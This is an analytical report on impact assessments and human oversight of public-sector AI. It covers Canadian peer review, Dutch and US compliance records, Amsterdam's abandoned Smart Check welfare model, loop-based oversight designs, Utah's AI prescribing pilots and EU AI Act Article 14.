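Three caseworkers have only 27 hours a month left after reviewing the flagged claims. The assessors may also have asked for checks on a random sample of the claims that the model passed. Checking 200 of those at 20 minutes each would raise the monthly total to 400 hours, and the city would need a fourth caseworker. If one of the three is ill for a month, the other two have 14.4 minutes to review each flagged claim.

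The 20 minutes is the easiest figure to manipulate. A manager who can afford only one caseworker can make one seem enough by assuming that a review takes seven minutes. The city should test the figure by giving caseworkers old claims whose outcome it already knows and seeing how many wrong flags they catch at different speeds. If it can't pay for the review time the test shows is needed, it could set the model to flag fewer claims and accept that it will miss more fraud and error. In either case, the assessment should include the hours of review, so that the official who accepts the remaining risk can see how much review the city is paying for.

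### Who checks the assessors

In most of these schemes, the organisation that wants the system assesses it. Its staff know the process, can start early and can change the design as soon as they find a problem, whereas an outsider might need months to understand how the city handles claims. But the same staff may have promised savings or staked their reputations on the project. If they settle every doubtful answer in their own favour, they can produce a reassuring assessment without lying.

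The Spanish consumer federation CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) criticises the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a form. The EU AI Act also lets deployers reuse earlier assessments, including the provider's. This saves repeated work, but a city could end up relying on the judgement of the company that sold it the model.

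Practitioners may also struggle for reasons unrelated to bias. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, note that developer teams often find it hard even to begin an assessment, and that existing templates use terms only specialists understand. They designed a new template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts, then filled it in for an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings. Another 13 practitioners and experts gave it average ratings of about 4 out of 5 and found it more complete than a conventional report.

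This is decent evidence that a better form makes the work easier, but weak evidence that a self-assessment finds the harms, because the raters judged the report without comparing it with the app's actual effects on people. The participants came from the professions that write and check such reports, and none took part as a representative of the employees the app would monitor.

One remedy is internal review, by an audit department or a data protection officer. An internal reviewer can see confidential files, talk to the caseworkers and check again six months later. Under the GDPR, employers may not instruct data protection officers on how to do their job or dismiss them for doing it. But the officers still work for the organisation whose project they are criticising, and an officer who helped to write the assessment is badly placed to find its faults.

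Canada has gone further and requires peer review by experts for all but the lowest impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tied the number of experts, the training of staff and the approval needed to the level in the directive's 2023 text:

| Level | Expert reviewers | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | None | None |
| II | At least one | Documentation on the system | None |
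| III | At least one | Documentation and completed courses | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | At least two | Documentation, recurring courses and a check on completion | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The 2024 proposals would have filled some of the gaps by adding training for staff at every level and approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II. When the Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, it said the changes strengthened senior-level accountability.

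The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes a review that should take one to three months. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience and must disclose any conflict of interest. They first check the questionnaire answers against the evidence, and should go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. They also examine the instructions given to employees, so a reviewer could notice, for example, that the assessment mentions shift workers but the caseworkers' manual doesn't. At Level IV, reviewers must write at least two independent reports.

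The department still has a good deal of control. It chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. It can reject their recommendations if it explains why, and it can sometimes publish a summary instead of the full report. Reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's results. The final report goes to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, who considers it before launch and may well want the system to go ahead.

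A more basic weakness is that the department's own score determines whether anyone reviews the project. A project scored at Level I gets no review, as happened with the later of the two Canadian unemployment insurance projects, which was one answer short of Level II. The government could fix this cheaply by having somebody outside the department review a random sample of Level I assessments.

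## What impact assessments have changed in practice

An impact assessment protects claimants only if the organisation carries it out, the assessors find the real problems, and someone then changes or drops the system. Outsiders can count published assessments but have much more difficulty seeing what the assessors overlooked or what managers did with the findings.

### Whether organisations do the assessments

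Dutch cities have had to carry out data protection impact assessments for high-risk processing since 2018. In *AVG Onderzoek*, a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) asked the ten largest municipalities for their assessments of algorithms that profile people or detect fraud in welfare and enforcement. Four cities sent documents, covering 11 algorithms. Two said they used no such algorithms, and three answered too late for the study. Tilburg used such algorithms but had no assessments of them. It had also listed 13 algorithms in the national register without a data protection assessment for any of the processes they supported, though some of those processes may have been too low-risk to need one.

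A city that needs more than six months to produce an impact assessment is probably not using it to supervise the system, although a late answer doesn't prove that the assessment is missing.

A Canadian federal directive requires agencies to publish their impact assessments. In April 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, released a register of 303 automated tools, nearly all of them in federal agencies. The government had published 18 impact assessments by then. The gap overstates non-compliance, because the directive covers only administrative decisions and exempts systems from before April 2020. Nobody outside government could tell how many of the tools without a published assessment were exempt.

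US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to assess their high-impact AI or stop using it. They reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a rebuilt version of the official data, counts 445 of these (about 12%) as high-impact. Agencies decided that another 110 were not high-impact, although the rules presume that they are.

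Agencies apply the "high-impact" label at very different rates. The Department of Health and Human Services gave it to two of its nearly 450 AI uses, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, while the Department of Veterans Affairs gave it to 59% of its own. The departments' different work explains some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that a health department has almost no AI that significantly affects health.

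By the deadline, Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. Other agencies had gaps, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Department of Energy relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact, which, FedScoop notes, freed them from the requirements.

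*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to report the waivers they grant themselves. An agency doesn't need a waiver if it relabels a system as not high-impact. Relabeling and waivers have each since become easier in some cases. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Two months later, FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reported that the department's chief AI officer could now waive any requirement in its AI directive, even a ban on a particular use.

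Since July 2023, New York City employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit is much narrower than an impact assessment, since it mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that students who searched the websites of 391 employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers decide whether they rely on a tool heavily enough for the law to apply, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

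### What assessors look for

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five EU countries about what organisations examine when they assess a system. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risk, and some also checked for bias.

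They overlooked some basic rights. Nobody working on public benefits mentioned the right to social security and social assistance, and nobody in education mentioned the right to education. One organisation that used AI to search for information on asylum seekers' countries of origin described respect for the right to asylum as an "unspoken premise". A company developing dialect detection for asylum cases first saw no risk to that right, then acknowledged that its tool's evidence might influence the decision.

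Finding a problem didn't always lead to action either. One employer had measured bias by gender and age, and reported that the exercise raised awareness but produced no new process, measure or policy. But a deployer of a reading test realised that the test might underrate children who spoke another language at home, and asked the provider to adjust the texts and let teachers register second-language learners.

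The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before any duty under Article 27 applied. They show that organisations will bring little experience to the EU's new assessment, but not that the assessment fails. The sample is too small to estimate how common each failing is. FRA found that interviewees relied strongly on human oversight to reduce risk and had little evidence on which safeguards work.

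### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check is the real system most like the invented city's model, and Amsterdam did far more to assess it than most organisations would. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

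Amsterdam began designing a model in 2019 to screen new welfare applications. Caseworkers had been screening them by hand, passing doubtful applications to investigators who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and find more of the real errors, saving €2.4 million a year.

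The developers chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity.

The city carried out several assessments, including a data protection assessment and the Dutch human rights assessment (FRAIA), according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* (2025) entry. Its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the application. Staff had training and written instructions on automation bias.

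The developers hid the risk score from caseworkers in case they skimmed applications with low scores. Caseworkers saw only a yes or no and the factors behind it. Bagchi reports that, in the city's own evaluation, those factors did not guide the caseworkers' further enquiries.

Only the Participation Council, a panel of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amsterdam removed some variables the council had criticised, including year of birth, and continued.

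#### The bias before and after correction

The city then ran the model on applications from the previous year and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women. When the city tested its caseworkers in the same way, they showed roughly the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

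Whether the model was biased against a group also depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants in order who were wrongly flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
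| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data warranted investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When those rates differ, a model that makes mistakes can't treat both groups equally on every measure. The rates came from human judgements and may also have been biased.

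Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. The developers reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had warranted investigation and more to those whose applications were in order, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The retrained model learned a weaker link between a migration background and a suspect application, and most of the gap between nationalities disappeared.

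The correction also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city hadn't checked for bias against parents.

#### The pilot and the decision to stop

In spring and summer 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. According to Lighthouse Reports, bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better than they were at picking the right ones.

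The cut-off score was probably too low for ordinary applicants, because more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. That would explain the excess of flags, and the city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's version is easier to check because it published its code and the aggregate figures. But privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran Lighthouse's tests themselves and couldn't fully reproduce the city's earlier results.

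The two accounts may disagree less about bias than they seem to, because the pilot was probably too small to prove discrimination or rule it out. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That gap of 3.3 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 13.

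Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The team had wanted about another year of testing. The council backed the decision in April 2024. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own test had shown to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. This makes it less clear that claimants benefited from the decision.

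The assessments before launch found problems, and Amsterdam changed the model in response. But the pilot's results were not predicted in any of the approvals. The project ended because the city tested the model on live applications and had made preventing discrimination a condition of continuing, neither of which Article 27 requires.

### The paperwork objection

Critics of self-assessment expect organisations to fill in the form and carry on as before. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) lists the potential for minimal compliance among the reasons self-assessments often fall short. The Canadian form with the same answer under both rights and dignity is an example of minimal compliance.

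Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, argued that the city had used every tool of responsible AI on an idea that was wrong from the start. A careful assessment can make a project look legitimate even if the people in charge never debate whether to profile claimants at all. Amsterdam had worked on Smart Check for years before its councillors learned of it, in the month the pilot was due to begin.

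According to the city's documents, people filled in 95% of welfare applications unclearly or incompletely. Bagchi asks why the city didn't tackle that first, since a clearer form might have made the model unnecessary.

Some Dutch cities went ahead despite knowing about a legal problem. Amsterdam staff admitted in an ethics discussion about a project to find residents in poverty that they were still looking for a legal basis and were ahead of the legislature, according to the minutes. Breda ignored its data protection officer's advice and continued intrusive home visits in poor neighbourhoods, although it knew it had no legal basis for the data processing behind them.

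Still, some assessments have led agencies to change AI systems or stop using them. Amsterdam altered Smart Check twice and then dropped it. It also stopped using ProKid+, which predicted which young people might commit crimes, because the risk of discrimination was too high. In the US, FedScoop reports that Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage, and that the Department of Labor says it paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards.

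The American cases are weaker evidence than Smart Check. Veterans Affairs may have withdrawn the four systems because they posed a risk to patients, the paperwork was late or nobody was using them. Still, the deadline to comply or stop using the systems probably prompted some of the withdrawals.

### The missing records of abandoned systems

There is no reliable figure for how often an assessment stops a system. A team that drops a project after a bad first draft may never publish the assessment or register the system. A Canadian department may abandon an idea at the design stage without leaving a public trace, and the Dutch register is voluntary. Published assessments therefore come disproportionately from projects that went ahead, and probably understate how often an assessment ends a project.

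The missing records could hide failures too. A system that was quietly withdrawn may already have harmed people, and a manager who cancels a project over its budget can later credit the ethics review. No one can observe what a team would have built if it had not expected an assessment.

Smart Check is an exception because Amsterdam handed over the system's code and documents and agreed to run outsiders' tests. Its entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use. But the entry still includes a claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats most groups more equally than the caseworkers did, and it includes none of the pilot's results.

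## Human in the loop, human on the loop and other oversight designs

Amsterdam planned for one employee to check each of Smart Check's flags before a colleague investigated the applicant. It could have saved time by starting every investigation automatically and giving the employee a few days to cancel it. A person would oversee the flags under both designs, but if that person were ill for a week, investigations would wait under the first design and go ahead unchecked under the second.

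### What happens if the overseer does nothing

With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person has acted on it. If the city's only caseworker is away, no flag leads to an investigation until they return. With a human on the loop, outputs take effect unless a person who is monitoring them intervenes, so the investigations would go ahead in the caseworker's absence. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. A manager may read about the investigations in a quarterly report, but only after the claimants have received their letters.

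A human in command decides whether and how an organisation uses a system. Amsterdam's alderman did this when he stopped Smart Check. People in command rarely see individual cases, so a city can have a human in command of a system without having one in the loop.

The same system can have a human in the loop for one effect and not for another. Suppose the city suspends payment as soon as the model flags a claim, and a caseworker then decides whether to investigate. A person is in the loop for the investigation but not for the suspension. If the caseworker is away for two weeks, the claimant has no rent money during that time, even though the city can truthfully say that a human approves every investigation. Nobody reviews the 9,000 claims that the model passes before the city pays them, either.

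### Where the terms come from

Engineers graded automation by the human's role long before modern AI. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles remotely and proposed ten levels of automation. The best-known version of the scale is in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The right-hand column below applies the loop terms to this scale.

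| Level | What the computer does | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Works alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop, unless the person can still undo the action in time |
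| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

At levels 5 and 6, the computer has chosen an action and the person can stop it. The only difference is that if the person doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but carries out the action at level 6.

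Parasuraman and colleagues also split automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level. The city could automate the collection of payslips and the scoring of claims almost completely, yet let a caseworker decide whether to investigate.

One objection to the ten-level scale is that it makes more automation look like less human control. If software automatically placed a cleaner's payslips next to the employer's rota, the caseworker could more easily reject a bad flag, so automation and control would both increase. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by fellow researcher Kaber, agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels specify what a person is allowed to do, but they don't predict whether a tired caseworker with 50 files will do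 it.

The loop terms owe much to debates about weapons. In a 2012 report, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch distinguished three kinds of weapon. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only on a person's command, one with a human on the loop attacks by itself but can be overridden by an operator, and one with a human out of the loop needs no human input. The group also counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

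Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace today's use of "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises serious actions, and in machine learning the person's responses help train the model. Their own definition therefore includes people who label data, who may never see a decision about anyone.

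Other authors define these terms differently. The European Commission's expert group, in its 2019 ethics guidelines, used "human in command" for control over when and how to use a system. *Human agency and oversight* (Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a person who takes an active part in every decision, as when someone operates a calculator, and acknowledges that the terminology is vague and inconsistent. A draft European standard uses its own categories. So when a supplier promises "a human in the loop", the city should ask what happens to a flag that nobody opens.

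### Six ways to organise the work

In practice, organisations choose among more specific designs, and can combine them.

| Design | Time the overseer has | Main cost | Errors within reach | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before effect | As long as the output can wait | A review of every output covered | Any error in those outputs | Staff approve out of habit |
| Independent second reading | As long as the case can wait | A full human judgement of each case, plus a way to settle disagreements | Any error in the cases read | The reader and the model make the same mistake |
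| Referral of uncertain cases | As long as the referred cases can wait | Review of those cases, and tests of the model's confidence | Errors where the model was unsure | Confident errors go through |
| Monitoring with a veto window | Until the window closes | Staff on duty whenever a window is open | Errors spotted before the deadline | Unread outputs count as accepted |
| Alert-triggered intervention | From the alert to the harm, sometimes seconds | Building and tuning alerts, and staff on call | Changes that someone thought to set an alert for | False alerts teach staff to ignore real ones |
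| Review of samples afterwards | Days or weeks | Review of the sample | Any kind of error, but only in sampled cases | Nobody acts on the findings |

Most people picture human oversight as a person approving each decision before it takes effect. This suits decisions that can wait, but Kopeinik and colleagues consider human-in-the-loop designs unsuitable for fast-changing systems that need decisions in real time. Even when there is time, users of AI agents can develop what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which they receive so many requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to them.

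In an independent second reading, a person judges the case without seeing the model's output, and the organisation then compares that judgement with the output. This fails if the reader can guess the output. A caseworker who receives only flagged claims knows that the model flagged each one, so the city would have to mix in claims that the model passed. Adding 1,000 of those to the 1,000 flagged claims would double the reading time from 333 hours a month to 667, but caseworkers would also see about 22 of the 200 missed claims.

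The benefit of a second reading depends on the reader and the model making different mistakes. If each misses one suspect claim in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. If the same forged payslip fools them both, the second reading adds nothing. Having two overseers can also make each feel less responsible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) documented the oversight of a hiring system and found this risk with its two designated overseers.

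Referral sends a case to a person when the model's score falls near the cut-off. Gaube and colleagues use the term handover for a human taking over because an AI system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. They distinguish this from error detection, in which the human must notice that an output is wrong. Handover is easier for the caseworker, who knows that these cases are doubtful. But referral can catch an error only if the score is near the cut-off. If the model wrongly gives a cleaner with irregular shifts a 99% probability of committing fraud, the case will not be referred to anyone.

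A veto window is risky when the overseer has too little time. The city's single caseworker can properly review only 360 of the 1,000 flags a month. The other 640 become investigations when the window closes. Unless the system logs which files the caseworker opened, these can't be told apart in the records from flags that someone read and accepted.

Alerts let the overseer do other work until something unusual happens, and they are good at catching sudden failures. The city's flags average 50 per working day, and chance moves the daily count by about seven, so an alert set at 75 would almost never go off by chance. A faulty update that doubled the number of flags would trigger it on the first day. An update that added five wrong flags a day would probably not trigger it for months, and each month 100 more people would come under suspicion. The monthly total would reveal that fault, since 1,100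 flags is well outside the normal range.

The overseer's job is also difficult. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs that gave operators a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. An overseer who has waited three weeks for an alert may be slow to understand it when it comes.

Reviewing a sample of cases afterwards does little for the people already affected. It is mainly useful for what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people look at results across many cases and then retrain the system, redesign it or change how staff use it. They contrast this with real-time oversight of single outputs and argue that effective oversight often needs both, along with a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual duties.

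### The city under three designs

Suppose the city's caseworkers never make a mistake, so they correct every error in the claims they read. The city could have them approve every flag, employ one caseworker who has a set period in which to veto flags, or let the model's clear results take effect and refer the 600 claims closest to the cut-off, on both sides of it, to caseworkers. Assume those 600 include 90 of the wrong flags and 60 of the missed claims.

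| Per month | Approval of every flag | Veto window, one caseworker | Referral of uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims read | 1,000 | 360 | 600 |
| Hours of review | 333 | 120 | 200 |
| Wrong flags corrected, of 300 | 300 | 108 | 90 |
| Missed claims found, of 200 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Errors left, of 500 | 200 | 392 | 350 |

The veto window takes less caseworker time than approval only because caseworkers read less. They correct 0.9 wrong flags per hour with either design.

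More staff or better training wouldn't change the two zeros, because caseworkers who read only flagged claims never see the ones the model missed. If a city's caseworkers caught every wrong flag, the city could report a perfect record, but they would have caught only 60% of all the model's errors.

Referral sends some missed claims to a reviewer because it selects cases by uncertainty, not by outcome. But it also lets 210 wrong flags take effect without anyone reading them. A city that cares most about innocent claimants would reasonably choose approval, since a missed claim mostly costs the city money. Reviewing only the cases a tool selects is a worse problem in hiring. If the tool rejects most applicants and the recruiter reads only the shortlist, the recruiter will never see the people it wrongly rejected.

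The city can combine approval of flags with checks on a random sample of the claims that the model passed. Reading 200 of those would take 67 hours and turn up about four missed claims. That is a lot of time for few corrections, and it gives only a rough estimate of the total, because four in 200 is compatible with about 50 to 450 missed claims in the full 9,000. Reading 1,000 would take another 267 hours and narrow the range to roughly 125 to 300. The city could spread that work over five months if the model and the claims stayed much the same.

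### Utah's move from approval to sampling

An organisation can also change its oversight design as it learns how well a system works. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Utah has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review. The pilot began on 5 October 2026. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the app scores the acne and chooses a treatment.

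The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients in each.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 400 | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them |
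| 3 | All later patients | Physicians check at least 10% each month, and review every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement immediately |

In the pilot's first stage, humans are in the loop. From the second stage, the app sends prescriptions without waiting for a human, so a patient may have used an unsuitable cream for several days before a physician sees the case. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong prescription can do in that time. The pilot covers only creams and gels, and Nolla's chief executive says their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app must block or escalate some patients, including minors, people with severe acne and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. The delay would be much harder to defend for a drug that can cause serious harm within a day.

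Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that, for Nolla to advance, the app's prescriptions must match the physicians' judgement at least 95% of the time and it must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient it should have passed to a physician.

These conditions are sensible but weaker than they sound. A physician who sees the app's choice before judging the case may agree because of it, so 95% agreement would be stronger evidence if physicians first chose a treatment independently. The strength of the hard-stop test depends on how many unsuitable patients apply. If 15 do, an app that misses one such patient in ten would still have about a one-in-five chance of catching them all. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested more than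 10,000 cases beforehand, which could make up for a small number in the pilot if enough of those cases involved unsuitable patients.

The monthly sample in the final stage can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are unsuitable. A 10% sample would contain one of them on average, and in about one month in three it would contain none. Utah has added other ways to find errors. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour. The company must also report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure to the state within 24 hours. Such a report pauses the app's independent prescribing and brings back physician review of every case. This alert-triggered intervention depends on patients noticing the harm and the company reporting it.

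An earlier Utah pilot shows that the length of a stage needs as much thought as the type of review. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. When Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The agreement originally let Doctronic advance to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total. If 240 of those had been for blood pressure tablets, the app could have begun renewing antidepressants without a physician's approval after at most ten antidepressant cases. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medications must now reach 250 separately, and the state must still approve the move.

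## What the law requires of human oversight

Utah could specify the physicians' review in detail because its agreement covers one app that prescribes acne creams. The EU AI Act has a single article on human oversight, Article 14, for everything from benefits models to medical devices. It doesn't prescribe a human in the loop, a human on the loop or any other design. The article will apply to new systems like the city's from December 2027.

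### Article 14 clause by clause

Paragraph 1, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. If the supplier intended the city's flags only to prompt a second look, a foreseeable misuse would be a manager stopping payments as soon as a flag appears. The paragraph emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so a supplier can't use the caseworkers' oversight to excuse a badly built model.

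Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out. For instance, the city's supplier could program the software to hold a flag until a caseworker has opened the payslips. It could also write in the manual that caseworkers should open the payslips. That instruction costs the supplier almost nothing, but it depends on the city giving caseworkers time to follow it.

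Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
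- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The fourth ability distinguishes between disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. A caseworker who disregards a flag decides the case on other evidence, and one who overrides it changes "investigate" to "in order". Neither action restores a payment that has already stopped, so the caseworker must also be able to reverse the flag's effect and release the money.

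A "safe state" is also harder to define for a benefits model than for a machine with moving parts. If stopping the model freezes all 10,000 claims, the stoppage could do more harm than the fault. The city would have to decide in advance whether unscored claims go straight to payment or to manual screening.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's preamble, explains that a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person. To keep the burden low, it allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, and it says an automatic log entry can be enough to record their checks.

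The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could remove the check where a wrong match would do the most damage. The rule also doesn't require a second reviewer for the city's benefits model, however severe the effects of a wrong flag.

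### Whether oversight has to succeed

Article 14 is almost entirely about what overseers are able to do. The Act sets no minimum catch rate. If the city's caseworkers had all five abilities and still caught only 60 of the 300 wrong flags each month, the 240 needless investigations wouldn't by themselves prove a breach.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue for a stricter reading. They treat effectiveness as the legal standard because paragraph 1 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. A provider that warns users about automation bias but never checks whether the warning works would not meet that standard. They see a considerable risk that providers will do this and treat giving notice as enough.

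Their reading is plausible, but the words "can be effectively overseen" describe a capability, and a court would struggle to read them as a guarantee that every error is caught. It is more defensible to read them as requiring that a competent person have a realistic chance of catching errors. Under that reading, a catch rate that stayed at 20% for a year would be evidence against the provider, the deployer or both.

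Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the bias also depends on workload, fatigue and whether staff answer for their decisions, which the deployer influences. They propose reading awareness of automation bias into the deployer's duty to assign competent, trained and supported overseers.

A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but an authority would first have to prove the breach. One bad approval can't prove automation bias, since a caseworker may have misread a payslip. Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the log's time stamps. If a log showed 40 approvals in ten minutes, or 15 seconds each, an expert could reasonably doubt that anyone had read the files.

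The authority must also know what the right decision would have been. In a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider treats its tool as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. From ten women and ten men, the tool picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test, although picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistical thresholds, so it isn't clear that an overseer who approves the shortlist has made a mistake.

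Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, so a supplier worried about liability might show caseworkers so many warnings that they reject flags they should have approved. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the burden of this overcorrection would fall on deployers and affected people.

### The draft standards

Technical standards could turn these general duties into requirements a provider can test. The European draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October, according to DIN's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The full draft costs €105 or more, but its table of contents is public.

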